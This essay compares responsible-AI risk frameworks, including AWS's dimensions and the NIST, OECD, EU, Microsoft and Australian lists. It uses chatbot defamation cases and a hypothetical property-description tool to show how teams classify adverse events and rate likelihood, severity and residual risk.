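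One reply to the objection is that opacity does have adverse events of its own. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to screen rental applicants, and the system rejects a woman because it has attributed a stranger's debt to her. Nobody can tell her the reason, so she cannot dispute it, and she loses the flat. A defender of the objection can answer that the adverse event is the false debt, which belongs under veracity, and that opacity only kept the error from being corrected.

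A correct refusal can also do harm. Suppose the applicant really does owe $300 on a bill she has forgotten, and would pay it the same afternoon if she knew. She applies to five more agencies that use the same system, and all five refuse her. The system has made no factual error, leaked nothing and treated her like everyone else. She is worse off only because she can't find out why she was refused. The event belongs under explainability if nobody can discover the reason, but fits better under transparency if the agencies know it and don't tell her. Having nobody to appeal to would come under governance on AWS's list, whereas the Australian principles that Xia and colleagues use cover the right to challenge a decision under a separate principle, contestability.

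The objection's requirement that an event do harm "alone" would also exclude events in other dimensions. A stolen file that the thief never opens may not make anyone worse off, yet few people would conclude that privacy has no adverse events. Controllability would fail the same test, because a missing off switch harms nobody until something needs to be switched off.

The other reply is that opacity often does no separate harm, and that the three dimensions are controls, which change the likelihood or severity of other events. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 descriptions wrongly lists a building as allowing dogs. If a link to the source beside each claim lets agents catch four errors in five, the rate of published errors falls to 1 in 5,000. If a label also tells buyers that software wrote the text, some of them will phone the building before paying a deposit, so they will make an extra call instead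 of losing the deposit. Here explainability reduces the likelihood of the error and transparency reduces its severity, so neither needs a separate row. AWS's *Guiding*, a page of the Lens, treats documentation in much the same way, advising teams to tell people who will rely on a system about its intended uses, limitations and failure modes.

Steimers and Schneider take a similar position in a 2022 taxonomy, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises. They list transparency and explainability, along with hardware and task complexity, among the factors that influence a system's reliability and robustness, so opacity is something close to a hazard in their taxonomy.

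NIST's diagram of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI shows accountability and transparency as one vertical box beside the others, because they relate to all of them. This fits the second reply, as does NIST's point that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. NIST also says that transparency is often necessary for redress when an output harms someone, which is consistent with the first reply. The diagram groups explainability with the other characteristics, and NIST refers to "risk from lack of explainability", so NIST does not treat all three disputed dimensions alike.

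Each reply seems right for different cases, so an assessor can choose between them for each event. If someone would be worse off even if every other dimension had no problems, as the applicant with the forgotten bill is, the event deserves its own record under explainability, transparency or governance. Otherwise, the assessor should adjust the likelihood or severity of the event that the missing explanation or label makes worse. Most products would then have few records under these three dimensions. AWS's "No risks identified" may be a fair result for a tool that writes product descriptions, provided someone checked for risks.

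### A chatbot that invents a criminal record

In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to *ChatGPT Allegedly Defamed Norwegian User by Inventing Child Homicide and Imprisonment*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. He had never faced any such charge. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that ChatGPT's answer included the real number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

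Veracity is the obvious dimension, but a case can be made for most of the others:

- **Privacy:** The campaign group noyb complained on his behalf that the answer broke the rule on accurate personal data in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which also applies in Norway. AWS's "appropriately using" data is broad enough to include this.
- **Safety:** An accusation of child murder is harmful output.
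- **Robustness:** A private person with no public profile is exactly the kind of topic that is scarce in training data.
- **Controllability:** In an earlier dispute over a date of birth, OpenAI explained that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

Explainability would apply if nobody could tell Holmen where the story came from, transparency if the product did not warn users about invented facts, and governance if nobody was responsible for handling his complaint. These three would bring the total to eight of the ten dimensions. The other two are fairness, which would need evidence that the model invents crimes more often for some groups, and security, which would need an attacker. Holmen would have had nothing to complain about if the model had given a true answer, so under the test for the disputed dimensions,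 explainability, transparency and governance do not count as separate records, which leaves five dimensions.

The case also shows why an assessor should state exactly what the event is. Holmen saw the answer, and it distressed him. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he feared that somebody else could read it and believe it. A chatbot telling a man that he is a murderer is a separate event from it telling his neighbour. The two events have different likelihoods, and the second is probably much worse for the man.

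Something like the second event happened to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled one of his concerts after reading a Google AI summary that wrongly said he had been convicted of sexual offences, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported in May 2026. The First Nation later apologised to him. MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million, and no court has yet tested his claims. He has said that the summary drew on articles about another man with the same surname. If so, the articles may have been accurate and the system failed to handle an ambiguous name, so robustness is a stronger candidate here than it was for Holmen. The AI Incident Database also lists event organisers among those harmed, so the case needs at least two stakeholder entries.

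### Counting one event several times

If a team files one invented conviction under five dimensions, it has five records of one event. Suppose the event happens in 1 answer in 20,000. Adding the likelihoods in the five records would give 1 in 4,000, which is five times too high. Kaplan and Garrick's requirement that scenarios must not overlap is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Where the records describe different harms or stakeholders, such as the musician's lost reputation and the organiser's lost concert, the team can add up the harms but should still count the event once.

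AWS's procedure only partly protects against counting the same event more than once. When a team finds several events along the same dimension, AWS suggests using the highest risk level among them in the final summary, so duplicates within a dimension do no harm. But a severe event listed under five dimensions could produce a "high" in five rows, and a manager who saw only the summary might think the system had five serious problems.

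The same safeguard can also appear in several rows, so a team might count its work more than once. AWS ranks the marketing projects by cost of delay divided by job size, which includes the work of reducing risks. The description project comes first at 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3, and the image project comes second at 10 ÷ 5 = 2. But "human and automated checks" is the safeguard in three of the image project's eight rows, and one review process could perhaps serve all three. AWS does not say that it counted this work more than once. If a team did so and corrected the job size from 5 to 4, the image project would score 2.5 and move into first place.

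Filing each event under one primary dimension avoids most of this, because the totals add up and somebody is clearly responsible for each problem. In the AI Incident Database, for example, an automated classifier filed Holmen's case under "False or misleading information". But this makes an event's other aspects easy to miss. A privacy officer who searched only for privacy events would not find Holmen's case, even though a data-protection authority received the complaint.

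Tagging an event with several dimensions keeps those connections, but it is hard to do consistently. The OECD's automated monitor collects news reports of AI incidents and labels them with the OECD's AI principles. In *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (OECD, 2025), Holmen's case has seven labels, including privacy, safety and human rights. In *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (OECD, 2026), MacIsaac's case has only two, "accountability" and "transparency and explainability". The entry mentions his fear for his safety but has no safety label. The difference in label counts may mainly reflect how the software classified the news reports, so it is not good evidence that Holmen's case was far broader.

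Large catalogues may have little choice but to automate classification. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify incidents because their volume is making human review impractical. A team assessing one product has far fewer events and can consider each individually. It could give every event a single identifier and one primary dimension, which determines who deals with the event and how it enters the totals. Further tags would help people find the event but would never add to a count. A sensible primary dimension is the one where a repair would most directly have prevented the event.

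James Keene's defamation suit against Google suggests how this would work. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, which alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article did not say so. If that is true, the primary dimension is veracity, and explainability would be a useful extra tag because a false citation makes a false claim more convincing. The complaint also alleges that the summaries repeated the claim in June 2026, long after Keene had told Google it was wrong. An assessor should record the repetition as a second event, under controllability if Google had no way to stop the claim and under governance if it had a way but did not use it.

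## How the main lists of dimensions compare

Keene's complaint falls under veracity because AWS's list includes that dimension. Microsoft's list doesn't, so an assessor using it would probably file the same false claim under reliability. The choice of list affects which events an assessor thinks of and how they classify each one.

AWS's ten dimensions can be compared with five other lists. NIST has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, and the OECD counts 47 adherents to them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements, written by an expert group that later turned them into a self-assessment checklist. Microsoft has six principles. The Australian government has eight, which appear in *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide from CSIRO, the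 national science agency.

### A crosswalk of six lists

The table matches the lists by topic and shortens some names. AWS's ten dimensions come first, followed by five topics that are not separate dimensions on AWS's list. Brackets mark topics that appear only in the explanation of a heading.

| Topic | NIST | OECD | EU expert group | Microsoft | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | (Safe) | (Robustness, security and safety) | Human agency and oversight | None | (Accountability) |
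| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Human rights, including fairness and privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy and security | Privacy protection and security |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | (Technical robustness and safety) | Privacy and security | Privacy protection and security |
| Safety | Safe | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety | Reliability and safety |
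| Veracity | (Valid and reliable) | (Human rights, including fairness and privacy) | (Technical robustness and safety) | None | (Reliability and safety) |
| Robustness | (Valid and reliable) | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety | Reliability and safety |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human rights, including fairness and privacy | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
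| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | (Transparency) | (Transparency) | Transparency and explainability |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Governance | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
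| Human wellbeing | None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | None | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Environment | (Safe) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | None | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Human rights and autonomy | (Privacy-enhanced) | Human rights, including fairness and privacy | Human agency and oversight | None | Human-centred values |
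| Inclusion | (Fair, with harmful bias managed) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Inclusiveness | (Fairness) |
| Contestability | (Accountable and transparent) | (Transparency and explainability) | (Accountability) | None | Contestability |

Some of these matches are loose. Governance and accountability share a row, but AWS's governance covers good practice among suppliers and deployers, while the EU group's accountability includes redress for people whom a system has harmed. An estate agency could follow every recommended practice and still offer no redress. The OECD principle is matched to veracity because it mentions misinformation that AI amplifies, a bigger and vaguer problem than a wrong service charge.

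### What most lists share and what few include

Privacy, safety, fairness and transparency appear by name on all six lists. Five lists name security, and the EU group includes it in its explanation of technical robustness. Every list except AWS's names accountability.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisations did not write their lists independently. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) adapts its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's recommendation. AWS takes part in OECD working groups on AI, and in its 2022 slides it presented its dimensions as following from the OECD's principles. If the OECD overlooked a topic in 2019, that topic might well be missing from some of the other lists too.

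Only three lists, all from public bodies, have headings for human wellbeing and the environment. NIST, also a public body, accepts that AI can harm "the environment, and the planet". But none of its seven characteristics is about the environment, which appears among them only in the definition of a safe system.

Suppose the condominium application puts six copywriters out of work. The EU group's heading on societal wellbeing would prompt an assessor to record this, and the OECD's reference to labour rights might too. AWS's list has no obvious prompt. Its definition of fairness, taken literally, is broad enough to cover the copywriters, but most people who see the word will think of discrimination between buyers.

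Only Australia's list makes contestability, the ability to challenge what a system decides, a separate principle. The OECD includes it under transparency, where it asks for information that lets people challenge an output that has harmed them. With that information, the rental applicant who was refused over a forgotten $300 bill would learn the reason, but she wouldn't necessarily have anyone to appeal to. An assessor is more likely to ask who hears the appeal and whether that person can reverse the decision if contestability has its own heading.

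Microsoft is the only one of the six to make inclusiveness a separate principle. In Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?*, fairness already covers the quality of service people receive, their access to resources, and stereotyping. The separate principle is useful for cases such as a blind seller who can't use the condominium application's upload form. The application may describe every flat equally well and still exclude her. NIST similarly notes, under fairness, that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

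Only AWS's list has headings for controllability and veracity. The closest match for controllability is human oversight on the EU group's list, but an application can have either without the other. A monitor that switches the application off automatically would make it controllable without any human overseeing it. A person could also read every description the application produces but have no power to stop any of them.

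The number of headings is a poor guide to coverage. The OECD's list has half as many as AWS's but covers more, because a single principle includes dignity, autonomy, social justice and labour rights along with fairness and privacy. AWS, however, divides its list into parts that an engineering team can assign to someone. A team that uses AWS's list can cover most of what it lacks by going through the last five rows of the table after the first ten.

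### Two meanings of "safety"

All six lists include safety, but they don't agree on what it is. AWS's definition is about harmful output and misuse, while NIST's is about danger to life, health, property or the environment. The difference shows up in cases like these:

| Event | Safety for AWS? | Safety for NIST? |
|---|---|---|
| The application puts a racist remark into a description | Yes, this is harmful output | Probably not, unless the remark endangers someone |
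| A fraudster uses the application to advertise flats that do not exist | Yes, this is misuse | Unclear. Buyers may lose property, but NIST discusses misuse under resilience |
| An AI system that runs a building's heating stops sending commands during a cold spell | Doubtful. There is no output to block and no misuse, so robustness fits better | Yes, the residents' health is in danger |

The OECD wants systems to pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse, which is closer to AWS. The EU group asks for a fallback plan, which is closer to NIST. Such a plan would have helped in the building with no heating.

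Suppose a supplier rates the safety risk of its AI heating system "low" because the system produces no offensive text and nobody has found a way to misuse it. A landlord using NIST's definition of safety could take that rating to mean that no tenant will freeze. Each would be using "safety" as a published framework defines it. The supplier could prevent the misunderstanding by printing its definition next to the rating or listing the events it considered.

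### How AWS's list grew

AWS named six dimensions in 2022: fairness and bias, explainability, privacy and security, robustness, governance, and transparency. It named them when it published its first three AI service cards, which explain what an AI service is for, how well it performs and where its limits are. Those cards covered matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing English speech.

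By December 2024, AWS was using eight dimensions. It had added safety and controllability, and widened robustness to "veracity and robustness". The new cards released that month covered generative models, such as those in Amazon's Nova family. This probably explains the additions, since a model that writes freely has far more opportunity to invent facts or produce something harmful than a program that checks whether two photographs show the same face.

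The November 2025 Responsible AI Lens from AWS lists ten dimensions, while AWS's main page on responsible AI still listed eight in August 2026. The Lens covers the same topics but splits "privacy and security" and "veracity and robustness" into two dimensions each. Two teams in the same company could therefore both follow current AWS guidance and produce summaries with different numbers of rows.

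Some definitions also changed while the names stayed almost the same. In 2022, fairness concerned subpopulations of users. It now concerns groups of stakeholders, including people who never use the system, such as the past occupant whose stroke appeared in a description. Governance used to mean an organisation's internal processes for responsible AI, but it now extends along the supply chain and so covers a supplier who swaps a model without notice. A system rated "low" for governance in 2023 might get a different rating today even if the system had not changed.

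### What the OECD added and the White House wants removed

The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI. It added misinformation as a concern and explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability, which it said had become much more important since 2019. It also asked for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly, and moved its text on risk management into the accountability principle.

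The US government has since moved to remove references to two of these topics from NIST's framework. According to NIST, the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked the agency with revising the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists this among the plan's recommended actions and attributes it to the administration's concern that AI systems should reflect objective truth and not an ideological agenda.

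In August 2026 NIST's notice described the revision as "in progress", and no revised version appears to have come out by early December. Version 1.0, from January 2023, is therefore still the current text, including the passages to be removed under the plan. NIST has also kept building on it. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile (a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting) covering AI in critical infrastructure.

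The removals may change little in the seven characteristics. NIST's chapter on them mentions neither misinformation nor climate change. The passages most likely to be removed are the explanation of fairness, which includes "concerns for equality and equity", and the advice to seek diverse views and build diverse teams. The definition of safety also mentions the environment, but this mention is about damage an unsafe system could cause, and removing it would go beyond the plan's wording. The companion profile on generative AI is more likely to be affected because it has an entry on environmental impacts. The plan names only the framework, though, so it is unclear whether that entry will stay.

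According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, the agency developed version 1.0 over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organisations. Some readers will see the removals as political interference with a consensus document, and others as the correction of a document that was already political. Either way, a company that adopted NIST's list as a stable, neutral reference has to watch for changes unrelated to how AI systems fail. It should at least note the version it used.

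### The case for a shared vocabulary

With so many overlapping lists, it is natural to ask whether everyone should use the same terms. Peter Slattery, who leads the MIT AI Risk Repository, complains in MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* that people discuss these risks "without a shared vocabulary or consistent framework". IBM researchers gave a shared vocabulary as one of their reasons for building a catalogue of AI risks. The argument has three premises:

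1. A shared vocabulary exposes what a list leaves out.
2. It lets people in different professions talk about the same risk.
3. It makes AI systems comparable.

The premises don't stand or fall together, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Does it expose omissions?

To build the MIT AI Risk Repository, researchers searched the literature for existing classifications of AI risk and copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number. An early version held 777 risks from 43 documents. The researchers sorted these into seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation, and 23 subdomains. According to MIT Sloan, earlier classifications had generally covered only a small part of the full range of risks.

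The early figures give a rough idea of why. The average document contributed about 18 risks (777 ÷ 43), so it could cover at most about 18 of the 23 subdomains, and only if each risk fell into a different one. Documents tend to concentrate on a few themes, so the true coverage must be well below that.

MIT also sorted the risks by cause, which none of the six lists in the crosswalk does. The documents presented 35% of the risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The other 28% fitted neither category, which in MIT's scheme usually means that the source did not make the intention clear. Deliberate fraud and an honest mistake call for different safeguards, but AWS's safety dimension covers both misuse and accidental harm. A team that also classified risks by intention, as MIT does, would have a reason to record the two separately.

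However, the researchers found all this in 43 documents that did not share a vocabulary. They translated each document's terms into one common scheme of their own, so the documents did not have to agree on anything. If all 43 had used one list from the beginning, they would also have shared its omissions, and nobody comparing them would have noticed. The missing environmental heading on AWS's list is easy to see only because the OECD, the EU group and Australia chose different headings.

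A short list can suit its users. AWS wrote the Lens for teams that build a specific product, which have little use for a full catalogue of the ways AI might affect the world. The premise is therefore true of a crosswalk, but much less clearly true of a single vocabulary that everyone adopts.

### Translating between lists

IBM has built tools for translating between lists of AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that groups risks by where they originate: the input, inference (when the model is running), the output, or non-technical matters. Within each group, the Atlas sorts risks into dimensions such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. Each entry explains the risk and why it is a concern, gives a public example where one exists, and points to related entries in other catalogues.

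Risk Atlas Nexus, a companion set of open-source tools, holds the Atlas alongside other catalogues, including those of MIT and NIST. It stores each catalogue as data and keeps a separate file of links between entries. Every link has a type. An "exact" match means that two entries describe the same risk, and a "close" match means that they describe nearly the same risk. "Broad" and "narrow" matches connect a specific risk with a more general one, and "related" matches are looser connections. A user can look up a risk in a familiar catalogue and find its counterparts in the others, or load a private list and link it to them.

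An example that IBM ran in November 2025 shows how rarely the terms line up neatly:

| Entry in IBM's Atlas | Type of match | Entry elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the environment | Exact | NIST's environmental impacts |
| Toxic output | Close | Two NIST entries, one on dangerous, violent or hateful content and one on obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Evasion attack (slightly altering an input to make a model err) | Broad | NIST's information security |
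| Toxic output | Related | MIT's exposure to toxic content |

Only the first of these translations can be made in both directions without losing information. If a bank records an evasion attack and its regulator translates the record into NIST's terms, the attack becomes "information security". Anyone who translates the record back can't tell whether the bank had an evasion attack or a stolen password. A company that has to report in someone else's terms should therefore keep its original record.

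Some of the looser links are also of doubtful value. In the same data, the "violent crimes" category of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, has a related match to the disclosure of sensitive information, and MIT's entry on toxic content has one to intellectual property. A connection is conceivable in each case, but an assessor who followed every related link would soon be reading about almost every risk. The example loaded 556 risks, but there are fewer distinct dangers because the same danger appears under several names and the tool also stores MIT's sorting labels, such as "AI" and "Post-deployment", as risks.

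AWS treats hallucination, in which a model invents facts, as a failure of veracity, while the Atlas puts it under robustness. NIST's generative AI profile calls the same problem "confabulation". The Atlas also links hallucination to "overreliance", an entry in a list by the software-security group OWASP, but that is a different risk, in which a person trusts an output too much. If the condominium application invents a parking space and the buyer checks the deeds, the model has hallucinated but the buyer hasn't relied on it too much. A team that confused the two risks might warn its users to check the text and think it had fixed the model.

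### Does it help professions talk to each other?

Bagehorn and colleagues point out that deploying an AI system can involve business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers as well as engineers. They report that companies considering AI have used the Atlas to start conversations and that it gives them a "palette or vocabulary of risks". A company can go through the entries, plan for those that apply and document why it set aside the others. The Atlas plausibly helps with these conversations, and a compliance officer who has never heard of an evasion attack will learn something from it. But Bagehorn and colleagues don't measure whether the people in these meetings understood each other better, and their evidence is their own account of how companies used a tool they made.

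A shared word can hide a disagreement that different words would have revealed. NIST notes that a system's designer may see the characteristics differently from its deployer, and that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. In a meeting about the condominium application, a lawyer might take "fairness" to mean compliance with housing discrimination law, an engineer equal error rates, and an estate agent that no seller gets special treatment. They could all approve the line "fairness: low risk" while believing different things about the product.

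An adverse event such as "sellers who fill in the form in Spanish get fewer enquiries" is harder to misunderstand than the name of a dimension. A lawyer and an engineer can disagree about which dimension the event belongs to and still agree completely on what went wrong. A vocabulary therefore helps most when each term comes with a definition and a few example events.

Vocabularies can also change for reasons unrelated to clarity. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, aimed at "establishing a common language" for the field. Throughout its announcement, the agency writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where almost everyone else would write "AI". NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, although it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more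 narrowly, for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, so an engineer in another country who came across a report on "agentic SI systems" could easily think it was about machines that do not exist yet.

### Does it make systems comparable?

This is the weakest of the three premises. Suppose two estate agencies use different applications to write property descriptions, and both report on veracity, which they define the same way. The first agency has staff check a sample of descriptions against the property records, and finds an invented feature in 1 out of 1,000. The second counts complaints from buyers and gets 1 in 5,000. The second application appears five times better, but if buyers notice and report only a tenth of the errors, its true error rate is 1 in 500, twice that of the first.

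Comparing the two would require the same vocabulary and the same test on similar properties. The frameworks mostly leave this to the user. NIST wants people to use their judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds. CSIRO warns that ratings can be subjective, particularly for principles that are hard to quantify, and recommends concrete measurements. This advice is sensible for a single organisation, but two organisations could both follow it and still measure different things under the same heading.

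Even perfect measurements may not show which of two systems is better. NIST gives the example of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If one rental-screening system makes fewer mistakes and another can give each applicant the reasons for a refusal, shared terms let a landlord see exactly how the two differ. NIST says an analysis can show that such trade-offs exist and how large they are, but not how to resolve them. The choice between the two systems depends on what the landlord thinks an applicant is owed, or on what the law requires.

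## How an assessment turns events into risk levels

A team with a list of adverse events still has to decide which ones to tackle first and whether it can accept the rest. To do this, it gives each event a risk level. AWS's procedure comes to seven steps:

1. Describe the use case.
2. List the stakeholders.
3. Identify harmful events under each dimension.
4. Set likelihood and severity scales for every relevant dimension.
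5. Look up the level of each event in a risk matrix, separately for each stakeholder.
6. Add safeguards and rate the events again.
7. Take the highest level in each dimension as the summary.

The condominium application can serve as the example throughout. All the figures for it below are hypothetical.

### From the use case to the events

The estate agency publishes 20,000 descriptions a year, and at first nobody reads them before they go online. Both details belong in the use case. The team needs the volume to work out how often an event will happen, and it needs to know which checks already exist so it can leave them out when rating the inherent risk.

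To identify stakeholders, AWS suggests starting from a diagram of roles in an ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) instead has ten prompts, such as who will use the system, who might misuse it, and whom it will evaluate "whether or not by choice". Microsoft advises teams to find at least one stakeholder for each prompt.

Microsoft's example is an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team treats emergency and scheduled surgery patients as separate stakeholders because predictions are less accurate for emergencies and the staff handling them may be under more stress. The team leaves out past patients because their training data is anonymous and the running system can't affect them. The estate agency couldn't leave out past occupants for the same reasons, because its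 application reads records about them whenever it writes a description.

To help with the third step, Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* offers sentence patterns for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. Following the pattern for errors, the agency might write, "If the application failed to leave out personal details when describing a flat, a past occupant could experience a loss of privacy." The writer has to name both the stakeholder and the harm, so "privacy risk" alone is not enough.

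The agency's team selects three events to assess. The application may invent a feature of a flat (veracity), reveal private details about an owner or past occupant (privacy), or use wording that discourages a group of buyers (fairness). For example, calling a building "perfect for young professionals" might put off older buyers.

### The scales and the matrix

AWS notes that NIST suggests using either categories from very low to very high or numbers such as 1 to 10. Severity needs a separate description for each dimension, because a serious privacy event differs from a serious factual error. *Foundations of Responsible AI* gives a scale for veracity that runs from "very low", meaning negligible hallucination, to "extreme", meaning persuasive, dangerous output that causes irreversible harm in the real world.

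The team has to define the levels in between. For the condominium application, "moderate" on the veracity scale might mean a buyer loses a day or a few hundred dollars. "Major" on the privacy scale might mean strangers learn about somebody's health, debts or family troubles.

The course text sets limits for the highest and lowest of its three likelihood categories, so "possible" covers everything between them. The last column converts the limits into error rates for the agency.

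| Likelihood | Frequency | Share of 20,000 descriptions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | More than 100 times a year | More than 1 in 200 |
| Possible | From once a decade to 100 times a year | From 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Highly unlikely | Less than once a decade | Less than 1 in 200,000 |

With a likelihood and a severity for each event, the team can read the risk level from the course text's matrix:

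| Severity | If highly unlikely | If possible | If frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Moderate | Very low | Medium | High |
| Major | Low | High | Critical |
| Extreme | High | Critical | Critical |

In AWS's example matrix, an event with low severity and a rare likelihood is a very low risk. The course text's matrix gives the same rating if "rare" means "highly unlikely". The course text calls its matrix illustrative, and an organisation can draw up a different one.

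A team that can't settle on one severity can look up the risk level for each severity it is considering. The course text does this for an assistant that checks medical symptoms. It rates the likelihood of a confident but wrong suggestion as "possible" and the severity as somewhere between "major" and "extreme", so the risk is High or Critical. For either level, it recommends human oversight, strong disclaimers and tight guardrails before launch.

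### Rating three events before and after safeguards

Here are the agency's ratings, with buyers as the stakeholder for the first event, owners and past occupants for the second, and the discouraged group for the third.

| Event | Severity | Before safeguards | Inherent risk | After safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented feature | Moderate | 2%, or 400 a year (frequent) | High | 0.3%, or 60 a year (possible) | Medium |
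| Private details leaked | Major | 1 in 10,000, or 2 a year (possible) | High | 1 in 400,000, or 0.05 a year (highly unlikely) | Low |
| Wording that discourages a group of buyers | Moderate | 1%, or 200 a year (frequent) | High | 0.2%, or 40 a year (possible) | Medium |

All three events start at High, though for different reasons. The application invents features 200 times as often as it leaks private details, but the leaks are worse for the people they affect.

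The team then adds safeguards. Software compares each feature with the property record and catches 85% of the invented features, which cuts their rate from 2% to 0.3%. A second program flags wording that seems aimed at one kind of buyer, and catches four cases in five. For private details, the team installs a filter that misses one leak in ten, followed by a human reader who misses one in four of the remaining leaks. Together they let through one leak in 40, so the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400,000.

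The figure for leaks depends on the reader catching leaks that the filter missed. A hint such as "adapted last year after the owner's illness" might get past both. If the reader caught none of the leaks that the filter missed, the rate would be 1 in 100,000, or one leak every five years. That is still "possible", so the level would remain High. Because both safeguards might miss the same leaks, the team should test them together. In an actual assessment, the rates would come from tests like this.

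These safeguards all reduce likelihood, but a team can also reduce severity. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public-sector teams, describes a clear response plan as an important but often overlooked option. If the agency could take down a description within minutes of a complaint, fewer people would read about the occupant's illness.

A safeguard can also cause new events. Microsoft has teams consider false positives and false negatives separately, because they may harm different people. If software that blocks suspicious websites misses a malicious site, users are exposed to it, but if the software blocks a legitimate site, the site's owner loses traffic. A privacy filter that deleted every phrase that suggested illness might also delete "step-free entrance", which a buyer who uses a wheelchair needs to know. AWS recommends mapping such conflicts, for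 example in a table showing where stricter privacy requirements would limit explainability. The second round of ratings should therefore cover every event, including any that the safeguards have added.

The ratings can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If the agency grew to 45,000 descriptions a year with the same residual error rates, it would publish 135 invented features a year and leak private details about once every nine years, and both events would return to High. CSIRO lists one-off assessment as a drawback of current practice, and the UK Government suggests reassessing when the underlying model changes and after each trial release. The agency would also have to reassess when its volume grew.

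### Summarising each dimension

Suppose the team had also recorded a second veracity event, slightly wrong room sizes, with low severity. At 300 cases a year before safeguards and 50 after, its level would fall from Medium to Low. Under AWS's rule, the summary for veracity would still be High before safeguards and Medium after, because the invented features have the higher level each time. The full summary would be:

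| Dimension | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | High | Medium |
| Privacy | High | Low |
| Fairness | High | Medium |

The summary is short enough for a manager to read, but it doesn't show how many events lie behind each level, and it may not show who is at risk. For the agency, an invented feature might be a low-severity event that leads to an annoyed phone call, and 400 such events a year make a Medium risk. For buyers the risk is High, so the summary shows High. A team can avoid some confusion by naming the stakeholder beside each level.

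AWS also uses a quicker version to compare two marketing projects. It rates the severity of each dimension from S to XL and lists possible safeguards, but does not rate likelihood separately. This may be enough for choosing between projects not yet built, but it would not show the agency's improvement, which only made the same events rarer.

### Australia's consequence levels

Governments have written their own severity scales. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes five levels, from insignificant to severe, for each of eight risks, including discrimination, stereotyping, loss of privacy, barriers to public services and damage to confidence in the government. Because it describes the levels in words, the table is easy to apply to harms that have no natural unit of measurement.

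The wording of a severity scale can change a risk rating a great deal. On the Australian privacy scale, an isolated exposure of limited sensitive data that affects a small group is "minor". A "major" event involves serious misuse of data about a large segment of the population. A leak revealing one past occupant's stroke would probably count as minor, however badly it affected that person. If "minor" corresponds to "low" severity in the course text, two such leaks a year would be a Low risk before any safeguards, compared with High in the agency's table.

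The Australian scale measures an event's damage across the public, which is reasonable for a government with millions of users. AWS's procedure rates the risk for each stakeholder, so the occupant's loss is not rated lower for affecting only one person. An organisation that used the Australian descriptions in AWS's procedure would underrate harms that are severe for a few people.

Some of the Australian levels also depend on how well the agency responds. For example, discrimination is "insignificant" when staff identify and deal with the issues before they cause harm. A team rating inherent risk should ignore that part of the description, because finding and fixing problems early is a safeguard, and the team would otherwise count it in both rounds.

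### Scores in the UK toolkit

The UK Government has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which gives a risk score between 1 and 25. A department can then give more weight to the risks it cares about most. If one event has several outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the one with the highest impact.

The toolkit sorts risks into nine categories, including financial loss and legal compliance, so it covers threats to the department as well as harm to the public. Privacy has no category of its own and comes up mainly under legal compliance and security.

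Likelihood goes by probability:

| Score | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
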